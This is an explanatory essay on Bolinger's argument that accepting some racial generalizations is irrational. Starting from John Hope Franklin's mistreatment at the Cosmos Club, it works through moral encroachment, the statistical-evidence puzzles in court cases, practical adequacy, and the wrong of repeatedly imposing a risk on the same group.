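# Renée Jorgensen Bolinger on why accepting some racial generalizations is irrational

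## The mistake at the Cosmos Club and the question it raises

Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and rational belief, ask when a fact about a group entitles someone to draw a conclusion about one of its members. In *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, Renée Jorgensen Bolinger (2018) takes up that question for generalizations about race, and her main example is a real event.

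On September 28, 1995, the historian John Hope Franklin hosted a dinner for friends at his club, the Cosmos Club, a private social club in Washington, D.C. President Bill Clinton was to give him the Presidential Medal of Freedom, the highest civilian honor in the United States, the next day. Gloria Ayee (2015) writes in *ABC's of John Hope Franklin* that an elderly white woman near the entrance handed him her coat check and demanded that he fetch her coat. Franklin politely told her that the club's attendants all wore uniforms and that any of them would be happy to help. She had taken him for an attendant because he was Black, and nearly all the other Black men in the club were attendants.

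In *Desegregating the Cosmos Club*, Franklin (2010) recalled some of the history behind that imbalance, including the scandal that followed when the club turned down Carl Rowan, a Black journalist and diplomat. In January 1962 the members resolved that excluding anyone because of race was incompatible with the club's principles. Some of Franklin's friends nominated him to test the resolution, and that December he became the first Black member. The club maintained that it had never had a color bar, but Franklin wondered why, if so, it had never invited W. E. B. Du Bois or Alain Locke.

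### Gendler's reading

The philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, made the episode a standard example. She sets it beside a CIA handbook's lesson about base rates, or how common a property is in a population. A pilot who identifies aircraft correctly 80 percent of the time reports an attack by a Cambodian fighter, in an area where 85 percent of the fighters are Vietnamese and 15 percent Cambodian. Most people trust the pilot, but this ignores the base rate, which is plainly a failure of reasoning. Out of every 100 planes, he would rightly call 12 of the 15 Cambodian ones Cambodian, and wrongly call 17 of the 85 Vietnamese ones Cambodian. Only 12 of the 29 planes he calls Cambodian, about 41 percent, really are.

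Gendler observes that the woman at the Cosmos Club doesn't seem to have made that mistake. Franklin was still one of very few Black members in 1995, so the likelihood that a Black man in the lobby worked there was very high, "high enough, perhaps," to make the assumption rational even though Franklin was wearing a suit.

Rima Basu, in *Radical Moral Encroachment*, gives numbers for a fictional version. A club has 500 guests, 5 of them Black, and 50 staff, all of them Black. Of the 55 Black people, 50 are staff, so the chance that any one of them is staff is about 91 percent. Bolinger makes the case more extreme by stipulating that all the other Black men in the club are uniformed attendants, and she notes that adding more Black attendants can raise the probability as high as one likes.

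If the woman knows that every attendant wears a uniform, she should conclude from the man's suit that he is not an attendant, however many Black attendants the club employs. Basu avoids this problem by giving her fictional club a dress code that requires tuxedos for both male guests and male staff. Bolinger keeps the uniforms and asks the reader to suppose that the woman's evidence does justify high confidence that the man is an attendant. The supposition is worth granting, because otherwise the woman simply didn't look properly, and we learn nothing interesting about racial statistics from her mistake.

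Gendler also applies the example to her readers. She leaves out the word "white" before "woman" when she quotes Franklin's memoir, and then bets that most readers had worked out that Franklin was Black before she told them, from the title of his book *From Slavery to Freedom* or from the coat check. Those readers did what the woman did, if anything with less evidence. Gendler consulted a list of leading histories of slavery, and as far as she could tell, none of its seven authors was of African descent.

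Gendler argues more broadly that human minds pick up such regularities automatically, which leaves people who reject racial inequality with a dilemma. They can decline to register the statistics, which means ignoring evidence. Psychologists led by Philip Tetlock found people doing this. Most participants thought it acceptable to base insurance premiums on risk until they learned that the risk tracked the racial makeup of neighborhoods. Or people can register the statistics and then work to suppress the associations that come with them. Gendler cites experiments by Jennifer Richeson and colleagues in which white students did worse on a test of mental control after talking with a Black experimenter than with a white one. The drop was larger for students who more readily associated Black faces with negative words. Gendler concludes that where race shapes social life this much, people apparently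 can't be "both rational and equitable."

### Where the fault could lie

Few people would defend what the woman did. The disagreement is over what her error was.

The mistake may lie only in the action. On this view, the woman had good reason to assume that Franklin was staff, but morality or good manners should have stopped her from acting on the assumption. In a footnote that appears in her accepted manuscript but not in the published version, Bolinger says that Frederick Schauer's and David Boonin's writing on permissible racial profiling suggests this diagnosis. In an example from Basu that counts against it, a person announces that women are bad drivers and then promises never to treat a woman any differently. The belief is insulting even if the person keeps the promise.

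Perhaps the belief itself is morally wrong, even though the evidence permits it. Bolinger says in the same footnote of her manuscript that Sarah-Jane Leslie's work on the moral costs of reasoning with racial generalizations strongly suggests this position. Gendler's discussion fits either diagnosis. On both, nothing is wrong with the woman's reasoning, and the second implies that morality can forbid a belief that a person's evidence supports.

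The remaining possibility is that the assumption was irrational, and philosophers who think so disagree about why. Some think that statistical generalizations about a group, or demographic ones specifically, are the wrong sort of support for a conclusion about a person. Bolinger lists Jody Armour, Lara Buchak, Sarah Moss, and David Enoch with Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher among them. Others, including James Fritz, Basu and Mark Schroeder, think that the moral reasons against believing that Franklin is staff undermine the permission to believe it that the evidence would otherwise give.

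Basu raises a hard question for anyone who blames statistics. People rely on them constantly. Someone who hears that there is a 90 percent chance of rain tomorrow and believes that it will rain has made no mistake, so something must distinguish that belief from the one about Franklin. Basu answers that a belief about a person can wrong that person, which no belief about the weather can do. She directs the question at Moss and Bolinger as well, but Bolinger can answer it, since on her account what a person may accept on given evidence depends partly on how bad a mistake would be.

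Pragmatic encroachment is the view that practical stakes affect whether a belief is justified or amounts to knowledge. In Basu's example, a waiter is "pretty sure" that none of the dishes contain nuts. That is good enough for a diner who merely dislikes nuts but not for one with a deadly allergy, though both have the same evidence. Moral encroachment is the view that moral considerations affect whether a belief is epistemically justified, meaning justified by the standards of rational inquiry and not only by those of morals or convenience.

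Moral encroachment is attractive partly because it promises a way out of Gendler's dilemma. If the moral stakes raise the standard of justification, the woman's evidence never justified her belief, and the conflict disappears. Goodsell and Hawthorne (2024), in *Morality Does Not Encroach*, say the view's supporters want this harmony between moral and epistemic demands, and argue that a complete harmony is implausible. Their objection applies to some supporters more than others. Jaakko Hirvelä distinguishes radical versions of the view, on which the moral status of the belief itself matters, from moderate versions, on which the moral status of the actions the belief licenses matters. He classes Basu's view as radical and Bolinger's as moderate.

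### Bolinger's thesis

Bolinger wrote the paper as a research fellow at the Australian National University. *Synthese* published it online on May 23, 2018, and in volume 197 in 2020, so citations give both years. She has used the surname Jorgensen since August 2021 and asks readers to cite earlier work under the name it was published under. According to her *Curriculum Vitae*, which spells the surname "Jørgensen", she has been an associate professor of philosophy at the University of Michigan since 2025 and also holds a named chair there in public philosophy, politics and economics.

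Bolinger argues that the woman's assumption was irrational, and not only rude or immoral. The woman took it for granted that Franklin was staff, but her evidence did not justify ignoring the chance that he wasn't, given the wrong she risked doing him. Bolinger's defense has two parts, which she thinks can be separated. The first is a standard on which it is rational to take something for granted if the remaining chance of error is too small to change what it is best to do, given how bad an error would be, or if the evidence is of a strong enough kind to justify dismissing that chance directly. The second is an argument that racial generalizations tend to make errors worse, because they expose the same people to the same mistake again and again. She includes "some" in her title because a generalization can meet the standard. If a mistake would do little harm, or would mostly harm the person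 reasoning, a high probability may be enough.

### Taking things for granted

All of this depends on a distinction between being confident of something and taking it for granted. A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, between 0 and 1. Acceptance is all or nothing. To accept a proposition p is to take it for granted in deliberation, and so to give no weight to its denial, not-p.

Bolinger gives the example of a person deciding whether to stop for groceries on the way home. Suppose this person's credence that the store is open is 0.99. If she accepts that it is open, she ignores the remaining 0.01 chance that it is closed when she plans. She thinks about what is in the fridge and how tired she is, and not about whether the store burned down this afternoon or changed its hours. Bolinger thinks she ought to reason this way. An ideal reasoner could weigh every possibility before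 each decision, but people have limited attention, and thinking about whether the store burned down would leave them less for the possibilities that matter. So to be rational, people have to accept a great many things without being certain of them, even though those things might turn out false.

Whether it is rational to accept something depends partly on the evidence, since nobody can rationally accept what she takes to be false, however convenient that would be. It also depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Suppose the shopper needs medicine that her child must have tonight, and the only other place that sells it closes in ten minutes. She has learned nothing new about the store's hours, but now she should call ahead. Bolinger describes the aim of acceptance as being "efficiently accurate", meaning true enough given what is at stake and what it would take to be surer.

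Acceptance also lasts. A person who has accepted p treats the question as closed, pays less attention to further evidence, and is disposed to act as though she were certain. Striking evidence can reopen the question, but she needs more evidence to reconsider p than she did before accepting it. High credence alone has none of these effects. A woman who was 91 percent confident that Franklin was an attendant could still have looked for a uniform before holding out her ticket.

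Bolinger leaves open whether acceptance is the same as belief, because philosophers define belief differently. Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder define believing something as being disposed to treat it as true, and on that definition the two look like the same attitude. L. Jonathan Cohen reserves the word "belief" for feeling that something is true, which makes belief and acceptance different attitudes. Bolinger's argument depends only on the attitude that, together with credences, guides a person's actions, and she says that this attitude is acceptance where the two differ.

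Someone who thinks the woman's only fault was in how she acted could object that acceptance is itself close to action, so condemning it still places the error in her conduct. Bolinger replies that acceptance is closely tied to activities everyone counts as epistemic, such as gathering evidence and drawing inferences, and that closing a question too early is a fault even in someone who never gets the chance to act on the answer. She seems right about closing questions, but her reply will not persuade a philosopher who holds that rational belief depends on evidence alone and who, like Cohen, distinguishes belief from acceptance. That philosopher can agree that the woman should not have accepted that Franklin was staff and still think, with Gendler, that it may have been perfectly rational to believe it.

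## Two court cases: when probable is not enough

Most readers already dislike what the woman at the Cosmos Club did, so it is hard for them to tell whether they also find it irrational. Bolinger warns against building a theory on a single case, and she adds two legal cases in which race plays no part.

She adapts the first, Gatecrashers, from L. Jonathan Cohen's book *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). Only 25 people paid to get into an event, but 500 are sitting in the stands. So 475 didn't pay, and the chance that any one spectator, say Alfred, didn't pay is .95. Those who paid used cash and got no ticket, so nobody can find out who they were. To hold Alfred liable, a civil court only has to find it more likely than not that he didn't pay, and .95 is well past that, but it still seems wrong to fine him.

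The second case, Blue Bus, comes from *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, a 1945 Massachusetts case. A bus injures Jones. The Blue Bus Company runs 90 percent of the buses in town and the Green Bus Company runs the rest, so the chance that a Blue bus hit Jones is .9. That seems too little for a court to hold the Blue company liable. Suppose instead that the two companies run equal numbers of buses, and that a witness who gets the color right 80 percent of the time says the bus was blue. The chance that a Blue bus hit Jones is then only .8, yet the testimony seems to be enough to hold the company liable.

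The figure is .8 only if the two fleets are the same size. In the original town, base rates would matter as they do in Gendler's fighter-plane example. Out of 100 crashes there, the witness would say "blue" for 72 of the 90 Blue buses and for 2 of the 10 Green ones. A report of "blue" would be right 72 times out of 74, and a report of "green" only 8 times out of 26.

If the legal standard were just a probability threshold, a probability of .8 could not meet it when .9 falls short. Georgi Gardiner, in *Legal Burdens of Proof and Statistical Evidence*, finds the same problem at every level of proof. In one of her cases, 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and security footage shows that one refused but not which one. People commonly take "beyond reasonable doubt" to mean 90 to 95 percent confidence. On that reading, the prosecutor could convict any prisoner in the yard, including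 the one who refused, because each is 99 percent likely to have taken part.

Bolinger concludes from this that the core of the problem at the Cosmos Club doesn't seem to be the kind of group involved, since a person's race is a deep and lasting fact about him, while a spectator just happens to sit in a particular crowd one afternoon. Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026), in *Profiling vs. Case-Specific Evidence*, treat Gatecrashers and racial profiles as different things, because people take a profile to have some real connection with the offense, and sitting in the stands has only an incidental one. This difference doesn't refute Bolinger's point that the puzzle arises without race, but it does mean that a solution for Alfred may not be the whole solution for Franklin.

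A verdict is also an official public statement, and Bolinger allows that stricter rules may apply to it than to private thought. She treats a verdict as the institutional counterpart of acceptance, since a court that rules against Alfred takes it for granted that he didn't pay when it decides what he owes.

### Practical adequacy

Evidence can meet Bolinger's standard for taking something for granted if it makes the chance of error too small to change which action is best, or if it is strong enough to justify dismissing that chance directly.

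Bolinger calls the first practical adequacy, a notion she takes roughly from Anderson and Hawthorne's *Knowledge, practical adequacy and stakes* (2019). To test for it, we rank the actions open to a person by their expected value on her present evidence, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. We then set the probability of p to 1 and rank the actions again. If the same action comes out on top both times, the person is practically adequate with respect to p, because becoming certain of p would not change what it is best for her to do.

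The numbers in this example are not Bolinger's. Suppose that fining a real gatecrasher is worth 1, fining someone who paid is worth −c, and letting Alfred go is worth 0. On the evidence, fining him has an expected value of .95 − .05c, which is above 0 only if c is below 19. If c is 10, the expected value is .45. Fining him is then the best action, and it would also be the best if the court were certain of his guilt, so the court is practically adequate. If c is 40, the expected value is −1.05. The court should then let him go, although it should fine him if it were certain, so it isn't practically adequate and may not take his guilt for granted on this ground.

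The result can change if the court has a third option, which is to find out for sure who paid, at a loss of .1. Checking is then worth .95 − .1 = .85, which is better than fining Alfred at once if c is above 2. A court that was already certain would have no reason to accept the loss of .1. So when better evidence is easy to get, even a modest loss from error is enough to keep the question open. Gatecrashers excludes this option because, by stipulation, there is nothing more to learn.

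Bolinger attaches three conditions to the ranking. It includes only what is good or bad about acting on p, so a bribe to become convinced of Alfred's guilt gives the judge no reason to accept that he is guilty. What is morally bad counts whether or not the person cares about it, so a judge who is indifferent to Alfred's rights must still include the wrong of violating them. Later decisions count as well as the next one, up to the point where the person can expect strong contrary evidence to reach her if she is wrong. The shopper who needs medicine tonight could take it for granted that the store is open if, were it closed, she would see its dark windows in time to go to the other place.

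The illustration also shows a weak point. Bolinger says that in Gatecrashers the harm of a single mistake is severe enough to explain why the court may not accept that Alfred didn't pay. If these are the only actions available, this requires a wrongful fine to be at least 19 times as bad as a correct one is good. The civil standard of "more likely than not" treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad, so c is 1. Even William Blackstone's maxim about criminal trials, that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, would make c only 10. Bolinger can say that making Alfred pay for something he didn't do violates a right, and that this matters far more than the money. But she needs some such argument, and many people who would refuse to fine him have probably never thought that the price of a seat mattered so much.

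### Strong evidence

Practical adequacy alone doesn't explain why the witness in Blue Bus does better than the market share. By the same arithmetic, a probability of .9 justifies ruling against the company as long as a wrongful ruling is less than 9 times as bad as a correct one is good, while for a probability of .8 the limit is 4 times. If a wrongful ruling were equally bad in both versions, and between 4 and 9 times as bad as a correct one is good, the market share would be good enough and the witness would not. So either testimony has some merit besides the probability it yields, or a wrongful ruling isn't equally bad in both versions, and Bolinger thinks both are true.

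The merit is evidential strength, the power of evidence to justify dismissing not-p directly. Philosophers have explained it in several ways. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher favor sensitivity. Evidence for p is sensitive if we would not have it if p were false. If the bus had been green, the witness would probably have said so, but the Blue company would still own 90 percent of the buses, so only the testimony is sensitive. Duncan Pritchard favors safety, which requires that p could not easily have been false, given that we have the evidence. The evidence against Alfred fails this test because he could easily have been one of the 25 who paid.

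Martin Smith proposes the idea of normic support. Evidence gives a claim normic support if the claim being false despite that evidence would require an explanation. If the witness says "blue" and the bus was green, there must be an explanation, such as bad light, poor eyesight or a lie. If Alfred turns out to have paid, no explanation is needed, because somebody had to be among the 25 who paid.

Bolinger adopts none of these. She requires only that strength be something other than probability, and she thinks testimony is stronger than a statistic on all of them. Her argument therefore doesn't depend on the outcome of an ongoing dispute. Michael Pardo has argued that the law needs safety rather than sensitivity, while *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019) defends sensitivity against him and questions the value of safety. But it also means that she never says how strong evidence must be,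 which matters for Blue Bus. *Statistical Evidence* (2013), which argues for sensitivity, describes a witness who is wrong about 30 of every 100 buses she identifies as Blue. Bolinger's own witness is wrong one time in five, and it seems that such a person could easily be mistaken. Her testimony may well be stronger than the market share and still not be strong enough to let a court ignore the chance of error.

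Other attempts to explain what testimony has that statistics lack also face problems. Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed that good evidence has the right causal connection to the fact in dispute, as when the color of a taxi causes a witness to report it. Gardiner tests this proposal against an example from Michael Blome-Tillmann. Oppy walks past a music venue, sees a crowd entering through an open gate, and joins in because so many others are doing it. The high rate of gatecrashing helped cause his offense, but the rate alone still seems to be too little evidence to hold him liable.

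Bolinger's appeal to strength differs from the usual forms of pragmatic encroachment, on which high stakes only raise the probability needed for acceptance. If the stakes are the same in both versions of Blue Bus, those views can't justify accepting the witness's testimony while rejecting the market-share evidence, because the market share's .9 passes any threshold that the witness's .8 passes. Bolinger instead requires evidence that lets a person dismiss a possibility of error, which even a very probable generalization often can't provide.

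She also uses practical adequacy in place of the usual talk of "stakes", which she finds somewhat mysterious. Philosophers often assume that practical adequacy fits well with the idea that higher stakes make it harder to know something, but Anderson and Hawthorne argue that the two are far from complementary. The fining example shows one way they can differ. If a correct fine had a value of 1,000 and a wrongful one −10,000, instead of 1 and −10, the stakes would be much higher but the ranking of the actions would be the same.

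### Where the mistakes fall

Bolinger's other explanation of Blue Bus is about who suffers from the court's mistakes. Suppose each town has 100 crashes, and each company's share of the crashes matches its share of the buses. In the first town, the court has only the market share and always rules against Blue. In the second, it has the witness and always accepts her testimony.

| | Market share (90% Blue) | Witness (equal fleets) |
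|---|---|---|
| Crashes Blue caused | 90 | 50 |
| Crashes Blue did not cause | 10 | 50 |
| Wrongful rulings against Blue | 10 | 10 |
| Wrongful rulings against Green | 0 | 10 |

The Blue company suffers 10 wrongful rulings in each town. The second town's court, which follows the witness, makes twice as many mistakes in all, half of them against Green. But the first town's court blames Blue for all 10 crashes it didn't cause, while the second town's court blames it for only 10 of 50. Under the market-share rule, nothing the Blue drivers do can clear their company, and Green is never held liable, even when its drivers are reckless.

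This unfairness is real, and it comes from the rule rather than any single verdict. If a court relied on market share only once, no one would suffer repeated mistakes, yet ruling against Blue would probably still seem wrong. Courts treat like cases alike, so it is reasonable to judge them by their rules. For a one-time decision, though, Bolinger would have to go back to the weakness of the evidence or the harm of that one mistake.

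In a later chapter, *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical & Individualized Evidence*, she relies less on strength and no longer assumes any deep difference in force between kinds of evidence. She says it is rational to settle a question only if one's credence is practically adequate and resilient, meaning unlikely to change much as more evidence comes in. Her example is a prison yard where 95 of 100 prisoners attacked a guard. If we learn that a prisoner named Alex is a pacifist, and that only 5 percent of pacifists ever take part in assaults, we can no longer rely on the 95 percent figure alone. A witness's report about Alex himself is usually harder for new evidence to undermine.

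She argues that practical adequacy is also harder to reach in the prison yard case, because a rule that relies on group membership puts every innocent member at risk, and prisoners may not be free to leave the yard. Witnesses' mistakes, by contrast, tend to fall at random or on people who look like the attacker. If they fell mostly on one lasting group, its members would also have a complaint against relying on witnesses.

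The later account deals better with a witness who is wrong one time in five, since it doesn't require her testimony to rule out error. It isn't clear that resilience helps with Gatecrashers, where there is no more evidence to come. In that case the account has to rely almost entirely on how bad it would be to wrong Alfred.

### Is the evidence alone to blame?

A simpler theory is that statistics about a group never justify taking something for granted about a member, however harmful or harmless a mistake would be. That would explain the cases of Alfred and the Blue company.

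Bolinger answers with a case she calls Hobbyist. You read old court cases to unwind at night. One night you read about the Blue Bus case, conclude from the market share that the Blue company was responsible, and never have anything to do with the case again. Bolinger thinks you have done nothing irrational. The judge had the same evidence but was not allowed to draw the same conclusion, because the judge was about to make somebody pay. None of your decisions depends on who hit Jones, so certainty would change nothing for you and you are practically adequate.

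Gardiner gives reasons to resist this in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, which defends evidentialism, the view that only evidence determines whether a belief is justified. Suppose you know that 95 percent of the birds in an aviary are yellow and that one bird has just died. You may believe that a yellow bird *probably* died, but in her view you may not believe outright that one did, even though a mistake would wrong nobody. If that is right, the hobbyist should have believed only that the Blue company was probably responsible.

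Gardiner also changes the evidence in the Cosmos Club case but keeps the mistake. In her version, the club's staff and members are more racially mixed, and the woman thinks Franklin is an attendant because someone told her so, though he may not have looked carefully at whom he was pointing to. With the right details, she is more likely to be wrong than in the original story, yet Gardiner finds the moral error less serious. She takes this as a sign that the original fault lay partly in forming an outright belief from a bare statistic.

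People's reactions to the aviary are less settled than their reactions to Alfred. Many people who hear that there is a 90 percent chance of rain just take an umbrella and think no more about it. Gardiner allows that someone with a ticket in a national lottery may be justified in believing that it lost, and that the aviary statistic may license a weak belief that is easy to give up. She adds that it is plausibly wrong to settle firmly on a judgment about a person from such evidence, and one of the passages she has in mind is Bolinger's description of acceptance. So she and Bolinger disagree less about the Cosmos Club than about the hobbyist. As *Merely statistical evidence* argues, anyone on Gardiner's side also has to explain why fallible testimony can support a belief when an equally reliable statistic can't. Both Gardiner and Bolinger could answer by appealing to sensitivity or normic support.

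The two court cases therefore don't show which philosopher is right. Both can say that the evidence against Alfred is weak in a way that its probability doesn't reflect. Only a case like Hobbyist, in which the evidence stays the same but what one may accept seems to change, supports the claim that the stakes matter too, and Bolinger admits that intuitions about it may differ.

Goodsell and Hawthorne suggest another way to separate the two factors. In their version of the case, Franklin looks uncannily like an attendant the woman knows, and she takes him for staff because of the resemblance. If her belief no longer seems epistemically improper to readers, they may have been reacting to the statistic in the original case and not to the moral cost of the mistake. In a similar pair of cases, you see either Ned or a stranger who looks exactly like him steal a book. In the second case, your belief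 that Ned is a thief is false and wrongs him, but Goodsell and Hawthorne think it is plainly justified.

The same test works on Alfred. Suppose that a guard saw a man climb the fence, and that Alfred looks just like him. A fine would wrong Alfred exactly as much as before, but a court that relied on the guard's identification would seem unlucky, not careless. The cost of the error therefore can't explain the difference, which is a problem for a theory that explains Gatecrashers by cost alone. It is not a problem for Bolinger's 2018 account, on which a close resemblance can be strong evidence because only a remarkable coincidence would make it misleading. She can also excuse the woman who mistakes Franklin for an attendant she knows. That woman has better evidence than a statistic, and looking like one particular attendant is not a misfortune that Franklin shares with every other Black man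 in Washington.

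## The Cosmos Club again: how repeated mistakes raise the cost of error

Bolinger admits that the Cosmos Club case is difficult for her view. The woman who took Franklin for an attendant caused him a moment's embarrassment, which is less serious than a court wrongly fining Alfred for something he didn't do. If what we may take for granted depends on how bad a mistake would be, and this mistake was little more than "a breach of propriety", then a high probability should have been enough for the woman to assume Franklin was an attendant. Bolinger answers that many people make the same mistake about the same group, which makes each instance worse than it looks by itself.

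### The wrong of imposing a risk

Bolinger starts from cases in which acting on a false assumption plainly harms someone. Punching Alejandro is fair play if he has entered a boxing match against you, but it is an assault if you are wrong about that. Accepting that he has entered means being ready to punch him without further thought, so accepting it on doubtful evidence already puts him at some risk.

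Bolinger suggests that how wrong it is to impose such a risk depends on how serious the harm would be (including how strong a right the person at risk has against it), how likely the assumption is to be false given the evidence, and how far the person making the assumption fell short of due care in checking it. She doesn't say how to combine these factors.

On this view, you wrong Alejandro even if you never meet him, or if it turns out that he did enter the match. You treated the question as settled too early, and only luck kept you from harming him. Most people similarly think a drunk driver does wrong even if he happens to get home safely.

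This has an odd consequence, which Bolinger doesn't discuss. Suppose the woman had judged by race alone and handed her ticket to a man who really was an attendant. On Bolinger's account, she would have wronged him too, by exposing him to the risk of a mistake. But she could not have wrongly taken him for an attendant, since he was one. The risk exists only relative to her evidence, which is how Bolinger defines it. A risk of that kind may be grounds for criticizing the woman's reasoning, but it is harder to see why it gives the attendant a complaint.

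### Why repetition matters

Risk can burden people even when the harm never happens. Bolinger draws on the legal philosopher John Oberdiek, who argues that exposing people to risk leaves them fewer safe options and so less freedom to shape their own lives. People who know about a risk may also go to trouble to avoid it, or live in fear of it. A Black member who can guess what will happen in the lobby might dress more formally than he likes, or stay at home. Someone who repeatedly faces the same risk continually bears these burdens.

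Race exposes people to repeated risk because strangers can see it, it stays with a person for life, and many people use it as a shortcut to the same conclusion. Bolinger mentions Black hotel guests mistaken for vagrants, professors mistaken for custodians, and a president mistaken for a valet. Any one of these mistakes may be trivial, but she argues that together they deprive Black people of chances to signal authority and high status, which limits their opportunities for advancement.

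The woman at the Cosmos Club made only one of these mistakes, so it isn't obvious why the others should count against her. Bolinger compares her to the harmless torturers whom Derek Parfit imagined in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each of a thousand torturers presses a button that turns up each of a thousand instruments by one notch. The victims end up in severe pain, though no single torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Bolinger claims that a person has a stronger moral reason not to do something when she knows it would add to a serious collective harm. She doesn't claim that the woman is responsible for more harm than she does herself.

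If that is right, an unusual inference should be less bad than a stereotypical one, even when the evidence is equally good. In *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling*, Cassell describes a club whose owner has a quirky preference for hiring red-haired staff. A guest named Alice takes a well-dressed red-haired man for one of them. Cassell thinks Alice's belief is presumably justified. Bolinger can agree, because few other people take red hair as a sign that someone is staff, so the man is unlikely to face the same mistake elsewhere.

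Bolinger's argument depends on how other people actually reason, and on what the person making the inference knows about it. She doesn't base it on the question "What if everyone did that?" because that test would count against Alice too. If everyone reasoned as Alice does, red-haired people would be as badly off as the victims of a racial stereotype. It seems to follow that a visitor from a country without the stereotype would have a weaker reason to hold back, although Franklin would suffer the same slight. An elderly woman at a Washington club in 1995 could hardly have been unaware of the stereotype.

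### How high the cost has to be

Bolinger gives no numbers, but we can illustrate her standard with some. Suppose the chance that the man is an attendant is .98. Handing the ticket to an attendant is worth 1, waiting for someone in uniform is worth 0, and handing it to a member is worth −c. Handing him the ticket then has an expected value of .98 − .02c, which is above 0 when c is below 49.

If c is 10, handing him the ticket has an expected value of .78. It is the best thing to do, as it would be if she were certain that he is staff, so she may take that for granted. If c is 100, the expected value is −1.02. She should then wait, although she should hand over the ticket if she were certain, so she may not take it for granted. The argument about repetition therefore has to justify a value of c above 49, and nothing in Bolinger's paper determines c. Someone who thinks the woman added very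 little to a large social harm could set it at 10.

It helps Bolinger's case that the woman stands to gain so little, perhaps a minute. It isn't absurd to think that a hundred people should each wait a minute for their coats to spare a man one more insult of this kind. A more important purpose would change the answer. If a guest had collapsed and the woman needed an employee to fetch a defibrillator, few people would blame her for turning to the man most likely to work there.

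The probability is more of a problem, because it rises as the club hires more Black attendants. If the club has one Black member, assuming that a Black person there is staff is rational as long as the cost of a mistake is no higher than the number of Black attendants. With 49 attendants, the chance that the assumption is right is .98 and the limit is 49. If a mistake costs 100, the assumption becomes rational when the club hires its 101st Black attendant. But the member is no better off, since every guest who reasons this way still takes him for staff.

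Bolinger remarks in a footnote that if an error would be bad enough, perhaps no probability short of certainty will do. That may be true when a life is at stake, but it is hard to believe about a coat check. She also allows the ranking of actions to give special weight to rights. She could use this to say that the member's complaint depends on how often people misjudge him, not on how many attendants they correctly identify, but she doesn't develop this view.

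The real case also has a simpler explanation, which is that the woman could have looked at what the man was wearing. That takes a second. If we subtract .01 for the effort, looking first is worth .98 − .01 = .97. This is better than handing over the ticket at once if c is above .5, meaning that a mistake is more than half as bad as a correct guess is good. A woman who was already certain would have no reason to look, so above that threshold her evidence falls short. This makes Bolinger's verdict on the woman more secure, but it also means that the Cosmos Club gives little support to the argument about repetition. Basu's fictional club is a better test of that argument, because guests and staff there both wear tuxedos and can't be told apart at a glance.

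### A nameplate and a costume

Bolinger tests her account with two variants of the story. In one, which she calls Bored, you want a drink at the club, see Franklin across the room, and take him for an attendant. You know that all the attendants wear nameplates. You can't see from where you are whether he has one, but you will be able to before you speak to him, so you walk over. Bolinger thinks you may accept that he is staff, because the worst that can happen is that you briefly believe something false and waste a short walk. The statistics are the same as before, but you will discover a mistake before it can hurt him.

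That assumes the walk itself is harmless. In *Moral Encroachment, Symmetry, and Believing Against the Evidence*, von Klemperer imagines a woman who, because Franklin is Black, suspends judgment about whether he is staff. She watches him around the room, looking for a name badge, or goes up and asks whether he works there. Either could insult him much as the original mistake did, and so could dropping the question halfway with a shrug. If believing he is staff, suspending judgment and giving up the question all put him at risk, von Klemperer argues, a theory that forbids risky attitudes has to require her to believe that he is a member, even though her evidence points the other way.

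On Bolinger's view, nobody can rationally accept what they take to be false, so the woman's evidence rules out that escape. Bolinger can reply that the woman doesn't need it, because she can stay unsure about Franklin and look for someone in uniform. Staring at him and questioning him are separate actions with their own costs, and if those costs are high, both will rank below leaving him alone. But the same reasoning applies to Bored. If he would notice you crossing the room to inspect his lapel, walking over has a cost too.

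The other variant, Alibi, takes place on Halloween at the Alibi Club, where all the staff are white. Franklin comes dressed as a staff member for fun. Everyone else in that uniform is staff, and a woman hands him her coat check and demands her coat. Bolinger thinks that she does nothing wrong, even though she believes the same false thing about Franklin as the woman at the Cosmos Club did, and also relies on something he shares with the staff. Both women also ignore a sign that he isn't staff, which was his suit at the Cosmos Club and is his being Black at the Alibi Club.

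Bolinger explains this by treating the wearing of a uniform as a social signal, a behavior with a publicly known meaning, like making an assertion or holding out a hand to shake. Such a signal usually provides strong evidence. If people can easily avoid giving it, someone who gives it misleadingly has accepted some of the risk that others will believe it, so he has less to complain about when they do. In Alibi, the explanation relies mostly on this weaker complaint. Bolinger concedes that on many accounts of evidential strength the woman's evidence is not strong, since she knows that some of the guests are in costume.

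In Alibi, however, Franklin chose the uniform, and the woman also no longer relies on his race. The second change alone would lower the cost of her mistake, because the mistake no longer belongs to the racial pattern. To find out how much the choice matters, we would need a signal that people can choose but that others read differently depending on the person's race, such as a style of dress. Bolinger says that some signals are too hard to avoid to have this moral effect, and she leaves the conditions to other work.

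She also thinks her account can explain why the law restricts unequal treatment based on certain characteristics, such as race and sex, known as protected categories. If many people already use a characteristic as a shortcut to the same conclusion, relying on it exposes the same people to the same mistakes again. That gives courts a reason to presume that generalizations about it are inadmissible, without first settling what a race is or drawing up a definitive list of categories. Red hair would qualify if enough people began to reason as Alice does. Her account doesn't fit existing law perfectly, because American discrimination law protects white people as well as Black people, while the reason she gives applies most strongly to whichever group suffers the repeated mistakes.

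### Whether the belief itself wrongs anyone

Some philosophers would say, without this arithmetic, that the woman wronged Franklin just by believing what she did. Goodsell and Hawthorne doubt it, and offer a case they call Universe Club. Because of discrimination, nearly everyone at this club from a certain marginalized ethnic group is staff. Sally, a union organizer from the group, sees Jim, who also belongs to it, and assumes he works there. She introduces herself, hoping to unionize the staff. Jim is in fact a club member and an eminent scholar. Sally drew the same kind of conclusion from the same kind of statistic as the woman did, but Goodsell and Hawthorne find it far from clear that she wronged Jim. They infer that Franklin was wronged mainly by something other than the belief, such as the presumptuous demand.

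Basu judges a similar case differently, but Goodsell and Hawthorne point out that the character in her story also tends to think of club staff as objects.

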